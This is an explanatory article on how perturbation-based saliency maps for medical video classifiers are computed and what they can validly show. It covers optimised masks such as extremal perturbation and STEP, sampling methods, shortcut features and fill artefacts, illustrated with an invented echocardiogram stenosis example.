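# Validity of perturbation-based saliency maps as evidence for video diagnostic models

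## What does a saliency map claim about a medical video classifier?

A saliency map shows which parts of an input matter most to a machine learning model's output. Researchers who train models to diagnose disease from medical video, such as heart ultrasounds or endoscope footage, often publish these maps alongside their accuracy figures. The map usually appears as a coloured overlay on a video frame. If the colour falls on the organ a doctor would examine, readers tend to take this as a sign that the model works for the right reasons.

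An algorithm makes a perturbation-based saliency map by hiding parts of the video, running the model again and recording how the output changes. A sparse map marks only a small part of the video, either one that is enough on its own to preserve the model's diagnosis or one whose removal changes it. The map's value as evidence depends on what someone wants to conclude from it.

### From clip to class score

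A video classifier f takes as input a clip x, which is a sequence of T frames, each H pixels high and W pixels wide. For each diagnosis c, it returns a probability f_c(x), called the class score.

*Efficient deep learning-based automated diagnosis from echocardiography with contrastive self-supervised learning* (Holste, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case, a classifier for echocardiograms (ultrasound videos of the heart) trained with a method called EchoCLR. The classifier trains on clips of 16 consecutive frames at 112 by 112 pixels, so each clip has about 200,000 pixel positions. One examination contains several videos, and the researchers average the videos' scores to get one score for the examination. A saliency map of one clip therefore explains only one contribution to the patient's diagnosis.

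Their 3D convolutional network slides small filters across height, width and time together, so a filter can respond to movement as well as shape. In a recurrent model, an image network summarises each frame, and a second network processes the summaries in order and passes information forward from frame to frame. A transformer cuts the clip into small blocks and computes how strongly each block should influence every other. Holste and colleagues name transformers as an alternative for their task. Frame-by-frame processing was still the usual choice in 2023. *Explainability of deep learning models in medical video analysis* (Kolarik, Sarnovsky and colleagues, 2023) found it in eight of the eleven medical video studies it surveyed, in some cases followed by a recurrent network.

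### Three families of saliency method

A saliency map gives a value to every pixel in every frame. Methods for computing these values fall into three families, each of which measures something different.

Gradient methods compute how much the class score would change if one pixel changed by a tiny amount. The map value at pixel p is the size of the derivative, |∂f_c(x)/∂x_p|. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes such maps as noisy. SmoothGrad, a variant covered in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), averages the maps from many copies of the image with random noise added. Saturation is a more serious problem. When the class score is already near its maximum, a small change to a decisive region hardly moves it, so the region looks unimportant. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of still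 photographs of the retina, lists saturation among the known caveats of gradient maps.

Activation methods start from a layer inside the network, where each channel responds to a learned pattern. The best known is Grad-CAM. It computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each channel, averages that gradient over all positions to get one weight per channel, adds up the weighted channels and sets negative values to zero. The map is coarse because the layer has far fewer positions than the image has pixels, and software then stretches it to the size of the input. Averaging the gradient also discards spatial information. *HiResCAM* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) showed on three-dimensional medical scans that this sometimes makes Grad-CAM highlight the wrong location.

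Perturbation methods edit the input. A mask m holds a value from 0 to 1 for every pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it. The replacement content r may be blur, a constant colour or invented tissue. The edited clip is

x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · r

and the algorithm runs the classifier on it to obtain f_c(x′). The methods differ in how they choose the masks. *RISE* (2018) samples them at random and needs no access to the network's parameters or gradients. Fong (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, instead set an optimiser to search for the part of a picture most responsible for the decision. Both worked with still images.

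A perturbation map is based on the score the classifier gives when part of the clip is removed, or when only that part is kept. Anyone with the model and the mask can repeat the measurement. However, the score is for an edited clip that may look like nothing in the training data, and whatever replaces the removed content may itself affect the score.

### An invented classifier with a text label

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to detect severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Each clip has 32 frames of 112 by 112 pixels. Patients with suspected valve disease go to a specialist room, where the ultrasound machine burns the words "VALVE LAB" into a corner of every frame. Other patients go elsewhere, and their clips don't have this text. The text therefore predicts stenosis quite well in this hospital's data, although it doesn't show the condition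 of any particular valve.

The label is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the collected data but is not a sign of the disease and may fail elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for the decision rule that exploits such a feature. Its medical example is a pneumonia classifier for chest X-rays that did well at several hospitals and surprisingly badly at new ones. The classifier had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its prediction. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes covid-19 models that used a label very similar to the invented one, the "portable" marker on chest X-rays, which generally indicates a sicker patient. Developers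 can remove some of these features before training. Holste and colleagues blanked out everything outside the central ultrasound image, a step the developers of the invented classifier skipped.

Suppose an analyst computes a preservation mask, which keeps a small region that is enough to maintain the class score. The mask keeps 2 percent of the clip, about 8,000 of 401,000 pixels, or a patch of roughly 16 by 16 pixels in each frame. The patch lies over the aortic valve. The full clip scores 0.94 for stenosis, and the masked clip scores 0.91. A cardiologist finds the map convincing.

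The cardiologist has judged the map's plausibility, which is how well it matches what a clinician would look at. Its faithfulness is how well it matches what the model relies on. The distinction in this form comes from research on text models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that confusing the two is dangerous and that human judgement can measure only plausibility. People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. A map that highlighted the words "VALVE LAB" would seem absurd to the cardiologist, but it might be perfectly faithful, and it would be more useful than the map the cardiologist judged.

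Even if doctors make better decisions with a saliency map, the map may not show how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map over text that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, but not how the model reached them.

Measuring faithfulness is harder, because nobody has an independent record of what the model relies on. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) advised researchers not to claim faithfulness until that problem is solved. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, at least for language models. Few medical video studies have examined it. Only three of the eleven in the survey by Kolarik and colleagues evaluated their explanations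 in any way.

### Four claims behind one picture

Holste and colleagues say they made saliency maps partly to "rule out reliance on spurious shortcuts that are unrelated to diagnostic signal". Their Grad-CAM maps of four confident predictions highlighted areas close to the aortic valve. Many others reason the same way. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes heat maps as a way to pinpoint whether a tool is focusing on the relevant parts of an image. The review *Eye Tracking-Enhanced Deep Learning for Medical Image Analysis* states that maps let users evaluate whether a model uses clinically relevant features.

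In the invented case, the picture of a highlighted valve could be offered in support of any of these claims:

1. The class score for this clip depends on the valve region.
2. The classifier relies on the valve region in general.
3. Within that region, the classifier uses the clinical sign, which is thickened leaflets that barely open.
4. The classifier's diagnoses will hold in new patients.

**Dependence in one clip.** This claim is the closest to what a perturbation map measures, but it still needs a further test. The preservation mask shows that the valve region is enough for a high score, but not that the score depends on it. If the analyst hid everything except the text label, the score might still be 0.90, which would mean that either region is enough. The analyst should therefore also delete the valve region and leave the rest of the clip in place. A fall from 0.94 to 0.35 would be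 good evidence of dependence, provided that other kinds of replacement content gave a similar fall. A score that stayed at 0.92 would suggest that the label, or something else outside the valve, is enough for the diagnosis. Grad-CAM maps need more checking because the method doesn't edit the clip and, as Draelos and Carin found, can highlight the wrong place.

Kolarik and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which concern a single example, from global ones, which describe a model's behaviour over a whole data set. A saliency map is local. Suppose a third of the hospital's stenosis clips come from the general ward and have no text label. The classifier might use the valve in those clips and the text in all the others, and an analyst who happened to map four ward clips would see four highlighted valves. To show that the classifier relies on the valve in general, the analyst needs to measure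 its dependence on the valve in a representative sample of the clips it will be used on, including ones it gets wrong or classifies with low confidence. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a user study with still images, found that participants who noticed the highlighted features did not necessarily get better at predicting the network's output. It recommends adding a global measure of how sensitive a class is to a feature.

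Showing that a classifier can use a shortcut takes less evidence than ruling the shortcut out. If removing the words "VALVE LAB" from one clip makes the score collapse, and removing other text of the same size does not, that clip proves that the classifier can use the label. To rule the label out, the analyst must show that nothing similar happens across the whole range of clips. The review of AI for electrocardiograms accordingly rates saliency maps as better at exposing a wrong focus than at explaining a model.

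Many features can share the region that a saliency map highlights, so a highlighted valve does not establish that the classifier uses the clinical sign there. The valve region of an echocardiogram contains the leaflets and their movement, but also the machine's brightness setting, the image grain and the degree of zoom. If staff in the specialist room habitually zoom in on the valve, zoom becomes a second shortcut, in the same region the cardiologist hopes to see highlighted. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the general point that knowing which part of an image a network uses does not tell us what it does with that part. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), heat maps of bird photographs usually highlighted the head or upper body whatever the species. The maps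 were therefore almost identical and did not show whether the classification depended on colour, texture or shape.

Video adds a difficulty because the sign of stenosis is partly a movement. Kolarik and colleagues report that saliency methods carried over from still images treat space and time together, so a user cannot separate the role of motion from that of appearance. The evidence came from clips of everyday activities such as juggling and javelin throwing. To support the claim about the clinical sign, the analyst would have to change the leaflets' appearance or movement while holding zoom and brightness fixed, then change zoom and brightness while holding the leaflets' appearance and movement fixed. A mask that hides or shows the whole region changes all of these at once. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that saliency maps rarely separate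 the causes of a prediction from features that merely accompany them, and that the risk is greatest when a map agrees with clinical intuition.

**Validity in new patients.** Even a classifier that does use the leaflets may fail at another hospital, where different machines render them differently or patients have other diseases that look similar. No measurement on the original clips can rule this out, and neither can a good score on held-out patients from the same hospital. Geirhos and colleagues show why with a toy problem. They trained a network to tell stars from moons in pictures where each shape always appeared in the same two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it fell to random guessing when they moved the shapes, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Test accuracy could not distinguish a network that used position from one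 that used shape until the arrangement changed. The same problem applies to the invented classifier as long as every test clip from the specialist room carries the room's label.

Saliency maps may also agree with medical criteria on one data set but not on others. In the retinal glaucoma study, the maps for diseased eyes agreed with medical criteria on the researchers' own data set, where most of them highlighted the upper and lower sectors of the optic disc. On images from other sources, accuracy dropped slightly and the agreement disappeared. Readers who saw only the maps from the researchers' own data would not have known this.

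Unlike the other claims, a claim about new patients can be tested without a saliency map, by running the classifier on patients from other hospitals and counting the errors. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) recommend rigorous internal and external validation in the absence of suitable explanation methods. They consider it a more direct way to reach the goals people often attach to explainability, and they caution against requiring explanations for clinical use.

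## How is a sparse saliency map computed by optimising a perturbation?

In the invented stenosis example, a mask kept 2 percent of the clip and the class score hardly changed. There are far too many possible masks to find one like this by trying them all. A clip of 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels has 200,704 positions. If a mask either keeps or replaces each one, there are 2^200,704 possible masks.

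Researchers therefore define an objective, a formula that gives every mask a number. An optimiser then changes the mask in small steps until the number stops improving. The objective usually has one term each for the class score, the mask's size and the mask's smoothness. Methods differ mostly in how they combine these terms.

### Trading size against score

The 2017 method of Fong, which worked on still photographs, comes in two versions. In the deletion version, the optimiser looks for a small region whose removal makes the class score fall. The preservation version produces masks like the one in the stenosis example. With x′ for the edited picture, as before, the optimiser minimises

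deletion: λ · (sum of 1 − m) + f_c(x′)

preservation: λ · (sum of m) − f_c(x′)

The sum measures how much of the picture the mask deletes or keeps, and the positive number λ sets the penalty for each pixel. Without this penalty, the preservation version would have the useless solution of keeping the whole picture.

The analyst has to choose λ, and the choice can decide the result even when the classifier is the same. Suppose one deletion mask removes 5 percent of a picture and lowers the score to 0.30, while another removes 10 percent and lowers it to 0.10. The optimisation selects the mask with the lowest total of score plus penalty. If λ sets the penalty at 0.01 for each percent removed, the totals are 0.35 and 0.20, so the larger mask is selected. If λ sets it at 0.05, the totals are 0.55 and 0.60, so the smaller mask is selected.

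An unrestricted optimiser also finds masks that fool the network. In one of Fong's examples, the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it left a pole intact and added sharp shapes to the sky. In both pictures, the score fell because of a pattern the mask had introduced, so the mask revealed little about what the network normally uses.

Fong took several measures against this. The optimiser works on a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values, which the software enlarges eightfold. It shifts the mask by a few pixels at random and averages the score over the shifts, so that a mask cannot depend on exact pixel positions. It also pays for roughness, meaning abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values. The deletion objective becomes

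λ₁ · (sum of 1 − m) + λ₂ · (roughness of m) + (average of f_c(x′) over the shifts)

with λ₁ at 0.0001 and λ₂ at 0.01 in the standard settings, and 300 steps of optimisation. These measures make the masks more sensible, but the analyst now has two prices to set.

### Fixing the area first

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, objected to this kind of sum. Score, size and smoothness have no common unit, so different weights produce different masks and there is no clear way to compare them. Their alternative, again for still images, is to fix the area and let the optimiser work on the score alone:

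m_a = the mask that keeps a share a of the picture and gives the highest f_c(x′)

This mask is the extremal perturbation for area a. The analyst repeats the search for several areas and then picks the smallest one that performs well enough:

a* = the smallest a for which m_a gives a score of at least the threshold

The threshold may be the score of the unedited picture or a fraction of it, such as 90 percent. The analyst still has to choose the threshold, but unlike λ it has a plain meaning, so a reader can understand and dispute the choice.

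The optimiser needs a way to hold the area fixed while it changes the mask. Fong and Vedaldi's earlier method added up the mask values, but a sum can be right when the mask is useless. Four values of 0.5 add up to 2, exactly as two ones and two zeros do, yet they half-hide everything. Fong and colleagues instead sort the mask values and compare them with a template that has the right number of ones and zeros:

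area penalty = sum of (sorted mask value − template value)²

For example, a mask might have four values, 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and a preservation ratio of 0.5. Sorted from largest to smallest, the values are 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the template for this ratio is 1, 1, 0, 0. The area penalty is the sum of the squared differences between them, 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.15. If all four values were 0.5, the penalty would be 1.0, even though they have the same sum as the template. The penalty is zero only when half the values are 1 and the other half are 0.

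Sorting discards the positions of the mask values, so the penalty would still be 0.15 if the 0.9 and the 0.1 changed places. The penalty therefore controls how much the mask keeps and how sharply it separates kept from replaced pixels, while the class score determines where the kept pixels are.

The optimiser then minimises the area penalty, multiplied by λ, minus the class score. The earlier trade-off also used a λ, but here the analyst makes it as large as the software can handle, which drives the penalty almost to zero. Once the area is nearly exact, the precise value of λ has little effect on which mask is chosen. Fong and colleagues start λ at 300 and double it twice during 1,600 steps.

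Fong and colleagues keep the mask smooth by restricting which masks the optimiser can produce. The optimiser adjusts a small seed mask, and a fixed operation turns the seed into the full mask. Ordinary smoothing would replace each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, which weakens isolated peaks. For example, averaging a row of zeros that contains a single 1, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, leaves a peak of only 0.5, but the mask is meant to contain only ones and zeros. Instead, they multiply each value and its neighbours by weights that reach 1 at the centre, and take the largest product. With weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, the peak stays at 1 and its neighbours rise to 0.5. The full mask can never change more steeply than the weights do.

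With a maximum, only the winning seed value receives a signal about how to change during optimisation. In practice, the software therefore uses a smooth approximation, a weighted average that strongly favours the largest values.

For each photograph, the search starts from a mask that keeps everything and runs separately for areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. The score is the network's raw output for the class, before conversion to probabilities. Fong and colleagues set the threshold at the raw score of the unedited photograph. A mask can reach this threshold without keeping the whole picture, because part of a picture can score higher than the whole, as happened with a photograph of a porcupine at an area of about 15 percent.

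By definition, if the extremal mask's area a* is 15 percent, no smooth mask with a smaller area reaches the threshold. An actual run gives a weaker guarantee, because the optimiser may stop at a mask that is better than all slight variations of it but not the best overall, and because the analyst tries only a handful of areas. Fong and colleagues checked whether the score rises with the area, as it should if the search works and hiding evidence only ever lowers the score. It did so at every tested area below a* for 98.45 percent of the validation photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

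The same approach works for deletion, where the optimiser lowers the score of the picture outside the mask. A hybrid version maximises the score inside the mask minus the score outside it. If the valve and the text label are each enough for a high score from the invented stenosis classifier, a preservation search can return the valve alone. A hybrid search would also have to lower the score outside the mask, which would stay high until the mask covered the text label too.

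### One budget for the whole clip

Li, Wang and colleagues adapted extremal perturbation to video in *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation* (2020). They tested it on clips of sports, other everyday actions and kitchen work, so neither the method nor its settings come from medical data.

Their edited clip is a mix of original and blurred frames. For frame t,

x′_t = m_t · x_t + (1 − m_t) · blur(x_t)

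This is the earlier formula for an edited clip with blur as the replacement content, so a mask value of 0.5 mixes the original and blurred content equally. The software blurs each frame separately, so no content passes between frames. In the still-image method of Fong and colleagues, intermediate mask values produce a weaker blur instead, but the two methods give the same result when the mask contains only ones and zeros.

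The simplest extension, which Li and colleagues call EP-3D, sorts all the mask values of the clip together. With v for the preservation ratio of the whole clip, the optimiser minimises

λ · (area penalty of m at ratio v) − f_c(x′)

Here f_c is the probability of the class. The limit on how many positions the mask keeps applies to the clip as a whole, and the objective does not set how many each frame gets. For a clip of 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels, a 5 percent mask keeps about 10,035 positions. A single frame has 12,544, so the optimiser could place all the kept positions in one frame and blur the other fifteen completely.

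Li and colleagues found that, in their 3D convolutional network, EP-3D masks tended to concentrate on the first and last frames and kept inconsistent regions from frame to frame. They tried giving every frame the same ratio, which prevents the mask from concentrating on a decisive moment. They also tried smoothing the seed masks over time with a bell-shaped filter. Penalising differences between successive frames is another option, but they argued that it pushes all frames towards the same mask.

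### The ellipsoid term in STEP

Li and colleagues preferred spatio-temporal extremal perturbation (STEP). It assumes that evidence in a video usually lasts for a while and moves gradually, so the region the mask keeps should resemble a tube running through the frames. Because no single formula describes every tube, they treat the tube as a collection of small ellipsoids (rounded blobs that extend over height, width and time) and encourage the mask to fill whole ellipsoids.

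An ellipsoid that spans T_K frames and H_K by W_K pixels contains the positions (t, i, j) for which

(2t/(T_K − 1) − 1)² + (2i/(H_K − 1) − 1)² + (2j/(W_K − 1) − 1)² ≤ 1

with t, i and j counted from zero. The software moves this shape through the clip and records the average mask value inside it at each stop. The average is 1 if the mask keeps everything in the ellipsoid and 0 if it keeps nothing there. A mask that scatters its budget evenly produces middling averages everywhere. STEP then applies the sorted-template penalty a second time, to the averages.

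For example, suppose one mask keeps a pixel in the first three of six frames, giving 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and another keeps it in every other frame, giving 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Both keep half the frames, so the area penalty at a ratio of 0.5 is zero for both. Averaging over windows of three frames gives 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0 for the first mask, and 0.67, 0.33, 0.67 and 0.33 for the second. Against a template of two ones and two zeros, the penalty is 0.22 for the first mask and 0.44 for the second. The optimisation therefore favours the unbroken stretch unless the flickering mask gives a sufficiently higher class score.

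The full objective, in the later version that Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, describe, is to minimise

λ₁ · (area penalty of m at ratio v) + λ₂ · (area penalty of the ellipsoid averages at ratio βv) − f_c(x′)

The factor β corrects for a change in size. Averaging spreads the same total over a slightly larger array, because the ellipsoid can overhang the edges of the clip, so the expected share of ones goes down. The correction is

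β = T·H·W / ((T + T_K − 1)(H + H_K − 1)(W + W_K − 1))

For a 16-frame clip of 112 by 112 pixels and an ellipsoid 8 frames long and 11 pixels across, β is about 0.59, so a preservation ratio of 15 percent becomes a target of about 9 percent for the averages.

This objective reintroduces a trade-off between terms that extremal perturbation had largely removed. The area penalty can dominate without harm, since every mask being compared should have the same area. But a smoother mask may keep less of the evidence, and λ₂ sets how much class score the optimisation trades for smoothness. Li and colleagues keep λ₂ far below λ₁ for the first few steps and then raise it to a comparable value, a rule they describe as empirical.

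Two papers use the name STEP for slightly different procedures. The 2020 version used an ellipsoid of 11 by 11 pixels by 7 frames, with a simpler estimate of the expected share of ones. In 2021 Li and colleagues compared several ellipsoid lengths and made 8 frames, half of a 16-frame clip, the default. Anyone reporting a STEP map should therefore give the ellipsoid size.

In both versions, the optimiser works on a seed mask that is seven times smaller than the frame in each direction. For 112-pixel frames, the seed has 16 by 16 values per frame, or 4,096 for a clip of 16 frames. The software enlarges the seed with the smoothing operation from the still-image method. Each seed value controls a patch about seven pixels wide, so the map cannot resolve anything much smaller, such as the edge of a thin valve leaflet.

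Li and colleagues divided each video into 16 segments and gave the classifier one frame from each, so the map covers only those 16 frames.

### Choosing an area and drawing the heatmap

A STEP analysis runs the optimiser once for each preservation ratio. In 2021 Li and colleagues used ratios of 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent. The following table uses invented class scores for a clip of 16 frames, each 112 by 112 pixels.

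| Preservation ratio | Positions kept | Average per frame | Class score of the masked clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,035 | 627 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 20,070 | 1,254 | 0.81 |
| 15% | 30,106 | 1,882 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 40,141 | 2,509 | 0.92 |

With a threshold of 0.85, the analyst selects the 15 percent mask because it is the smallest that passes. If the area it keeps were spread evenly across the frames, it would equal a square of about 43 by 43 pixels in each one. The true minimum may be anywhere between 10 and 15 percent, since the analyst tried no sizes in between. With a threshold of 0.80, the analyst would have selected the 10 percent mask from the same four runs.

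The smallest passing ratio shows how much of a clip a network needs to maintain its original score. In 2020 Li and colleagues used EP-3D to measure it for two networks. For kitchen objects, the 3D convolutional network needed 6.4 percent of the clip on average and the recurrent network 15.7 percent. For everyday actions, the figures were 17.0 and 28.0 percent. Two classifiers with the same task can therefore have sparse maps of quite different sizes. Li and colleagues suspected that the recurrent network needs more because it summarises each frame separately, and a frame that is almost entirely blurred contributes next to nothing.

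Turning the masks into a heatmap takes a further step. Many comparisons between saliency methods need a single most important point, which a mask of ones and zeros does not have. For photographs, Fong and colleagues had obtained one by adding up masks with different areas and blurring the sum. Li and colleagues do the same with their four video masks, using a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. Before the blur, a position in all four masks has the value 4, and a position that appears only in the 20 percent mask has the value 1. The optimiser produces each mask separately, so a small mask need not lie inside a larger one, although the sum is easiest to interpret when it does.

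The summed heatmap includes masks whether or not they met the threshold. In the invented example, the 5 and 10 percent masks failed to preserve the diagnosis but still affect which regions get the hottest colours. Nobody has run the classifier on the blurred sum, so none of the four scores in the table applies to it. A published STEP picture may show one mask with a measured class score or a summary of several masks. The caption should identify which, because a reader can directly repeat the measurement only with the single mask.

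STEP in this form is also a preservation method, so the deletion test described for the stenosis classifier remains a separate step.

### What the optimiser needs from the classifier

Li and colleagues call STEP model-agnostic and write that it works without knowledge of a network's internal structure. This is true of the architecture, since the same code runs on convolutional and recurrent networks, whereas Grad-CAM needs a suitable layer inside the network. But STEP still needs more from the network than its class scores.

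The optimiser uses stochastic gradient descent, which changes every mask value in the direction that improves the objective. For this it has to know how the class score responds to each value. Since x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · r, the response at pixel p is

∂f_c/∂m_p = (x_p − r_p) · ∂f_c/∂x′_p

The factor x_p − r_p is the difference between the original and the replacement content. The factor ∂f_c/∂x′_p is the gradient of the class score with respect to the edited clip, which the software computes by working backwards through the network. For a colour clip, the software adds up the product of these two factors over the three colour channels. In 2017, Fong described the method as extracting information from the classifier by repeatedly computing its gradient.

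A plain gradient map uses the gradient at the original clip, where the score may be saturated. The optimiser instead takes gradients at hundreds of increasingly blurred versions of the clip, where the score can still change.

A hospital that buys a classifier may receive only a program that accepts a video and returns a probability. The hospital can check a mask that someone else has computed, but it cannot run STEP as published, because STEP needs the classifier's gradients. Estimating the gradient by slightly changing each of the 4,096 seed values in turn would take 4,096 extra runs of the classifier for every step of the optimiser.

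Optimising the perturbation takes considerable computation even with access to gradients. Fong and colleagues used 1,600 steps for photographs. With the same number of steps, four preservation ratios would require 6,400 forward and backward passes for one clip, and an echocardiogram examination contains several videos.

### Sampling and occlusion

Some perturbation methods do without an optimiser. RISE, which hides random parts of the input, is the clearest contrast. Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024), in *REVEX*, adapted it and five other methods to video, again using everyday activities. Their video version of RISE divides the clip into a grid with 4 sections in time and 7 by 7 in space, which makes 196 regions. It creates 1,000 edited clips, and in each one it blurs about half the regions at random. The importance of a region is

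the average class score over the edited clips that kept the region

For a clip of 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels, each region covers 16 by 16 pixels across 4 frames, which is coarser than the STEP seed mask. The random choice of clips also adds noise, which declines with more samples. The original image version used 4,000 or 8,000 samples. But the method needs only class scores, so the hospital with the closed program could use it.

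RISE averages over many random masks, each hiding about half the clip, and does not limit how much of the map may be bright. An optimised mask describes one edit, chosen because it worked best. If the valve and the text label are each enough for a high score, RISE is likely to give both some importance, while a preservation search may select either one.

Two of the other adaptations in REVEX resemble the deletion and preservation versions of an optimised mask, but handle one region at a time. One blurs a single region and records how far the score falls. The other blurs everything except a single region and records how far the score rises above that of a fully blurred clip. With about 200 regions, each adaptation takes about 200 classifier runs. Neither can detect that two regions matter only in combination, although an optimiser or random sampling can in principle.

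A fixed block also fails to keep a moving object covered. Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues address this with adaptive occlusion in *Visually explaining 3D-CNN predictions for video classification*. They place rectangles at regular intervals on the first frame and move each one along with the optical flow, an estimate of how every point shifts from one frame to the next. Each rectangle traces a bent tube through the clip. They combine tubes that move in similar ways, hide the combined tube and run the classifier. If the score falls, the hidden content matters to the prediction.

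The tube follows measured motion, whereas STEP only favours masks that change gradually. On an echocardiogram, a tube could in principle stay on a moving leaflet if the flow estimate is good enough for grainy ultrasound. The experiments did not examine this, as they used sports and other everyday actions. Gaya-Morey and colleagues point out another weakness of flow-based regions, which is that anything absent from the first frame initially has no region of its own. This could matter in endoscopy, where a polyp may come into view halfway through.

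The basic form of adaptive occlusion needs only class scores, but one run for each tube takes time. Uchiyama and colleagues also offer a fast approximation. It takes the gradient at the original clip and estimates the score of each occluded clip as

f_c(x′) ≈ f_c(x) + gradient · (x′ − x)

so that a single forward and backward pass covers all the tubes. The approximation is good for small changes and can be poor for large ones, and Uchiyama and colleagues recompute the gradient at an occluded clip for tubes with unusually large estimated effects. The fast version has the same need for gradients as STEP.

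### Changing the update or the constraint

Lin, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Frequency Modulation for Visually Explaining Video Understanding Models*, kept the objective of extremal perturbation, including the sorted-mask penalty, but changed how the optimiser updates the mask. They were concerned that networks respond to fine, noise-like patterns as well as to large shapes, and that gradients carry this noise into the mask.

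At every step, Lin and colleagues use a discrete cosine transform, which is also used in image compression, to split the mask's gradient into waves of different frequencies across height, width and time. Low frequencies describe broad shapes that change slowly, and high frequencies describe edges, texture and noise. They keep a chosen share of the lowest and highest frequencies, discard those in between, convert the result back and use it to update the mask. For one network, they kept the lower half of the frequencies along each axis, which is one eighth of all the components, plus a smaller share at the high end.

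In STEP, a flickering mask can persist if it raises the class score enough to outweigh the penalty for its roughness. Frequency filtering applies to every update regardless of the score, so a pattern in the discarded range cannot build up in the mask. The analyst has to choose the two shares instead of λ₂, and Lin and colleagues chose those that performed best on validation videos. They acknowledge that making an explanation more consistent over time may make it less faithful to the model.

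A medical variant takes another approach to sparsity. Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues (2025), in *SSplain*, developed it for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies in which retinal vessels become wide and twisted. The input is a still photograph of the retina that software has reduced to bright vessels on a black background. The optimiser minimises

loss(f(m · x), y) + λ · (total variation of m)

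while the mask keeps no more than a set number of vessel pixels and every mask value stays between 0 and 1. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is small when the classifier gives the correct label y a high probability. Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring mask values. The replacement content is black, which makes a hidden vessel look like background.

The most important change is the strict limit on the number of pixels. Fong's 2017 objective charged for the sum of the mask values, and a sum cannot distinguish 10 pixels at 1 from 100 pixels at 0.1. A count can, but it jumps from one whole number to the next and so gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Sunger and colleagues get round this with a technique called the alternating direction method of multipliers, which divides the problem into easier parts. Each round works as follows:

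1. A gradient step improves the loss and the smoothness while pulling the mask towards two auxiliary copies of it.
2. In one copy, the software keeps the largest values up to the permitted number and sets the rest to zero.
3. In the other copy, it raises negative values to 0 and lowers values above 1 to 1.
4. Correction terms record how far the mask still differs from each copy and influence the next round.

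After 50 rounds the mask should nearly agree with both copies and so nearly meet both conditions. The standard limit is half of the vessel pixels, which is not especially sparse. The example pictures look much sparser because they colour only the top 5 percent of pixels. As with STEP, the published picture differs from the mask that the optimiser produced.

Extremal perturbation smooths its mask at every step of the search, although Sunger and colleagues argue that it breaks up the vessels because it starts from a rough mask and smooths it afterwards. The vessels more likely break up because the smoothing weights are round, while vessels are thin and branching. SSplain avoids this mismatch by restricting the mask to vessel pixels from the start. This requires a reliable outline of the relevant anatomy and prevents the map from highlighting anything else. For example, if a classifier for ordinary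 retinal photographs used a camera mark in the corner, a mask confined to vessels could not show it.

Sunger and colleagues tested the method only on the retinal photographs and on small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. Its total variation penalty compares neighbouring pixels within one image and has no term for time. The obvious extension to video would be to add differences between frames, but Li and colleagues had rejected this kind of penalty because it made the masks of all frames too similar.

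## How can the method itself shape which regions are highlighted?

A saliency map can mislead even when the optimiser finds the best mask under its objective. A masked clip is unlike the clips in the training data, so the masking itself may change the class score. A small mask shows only one region even when any one of several would be enough to support the prediction. A person may not be able to interpret the pixels that are kept, and the usual replacement content can leave movement visible outside the mask.

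### Scores that respond to the mask

When blur or black covers 95 percent of a clip, the score may change because content has gone or because a mask has appeared.

An optimiser tends to exploit the mask because it keeps any change that moves the score in the right direction. Li and colleagues point out that searching for a mask resembles searching for adversarial inputs, which are pictures altered, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network give a wrong answer. The swirls that Fong's optimiser added to a cup came from an adversarial mask. Smooth masks make such solutions harder to reach but do not rule them out. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) goes further than Fong's random shifts. Its software, which works on still images, randomly crops, rotates, blurs and recolours the masked picture at every step.

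Masks also distort scores when no optimiser is involved. A convolutional network cannot process an image with missing pixels, so masked regions must be filled with something, and no fill is neutral. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of blacking out parts of photographs. They use "missingness bias" to mean errors caused by the fill rather than by the loss of the original content.

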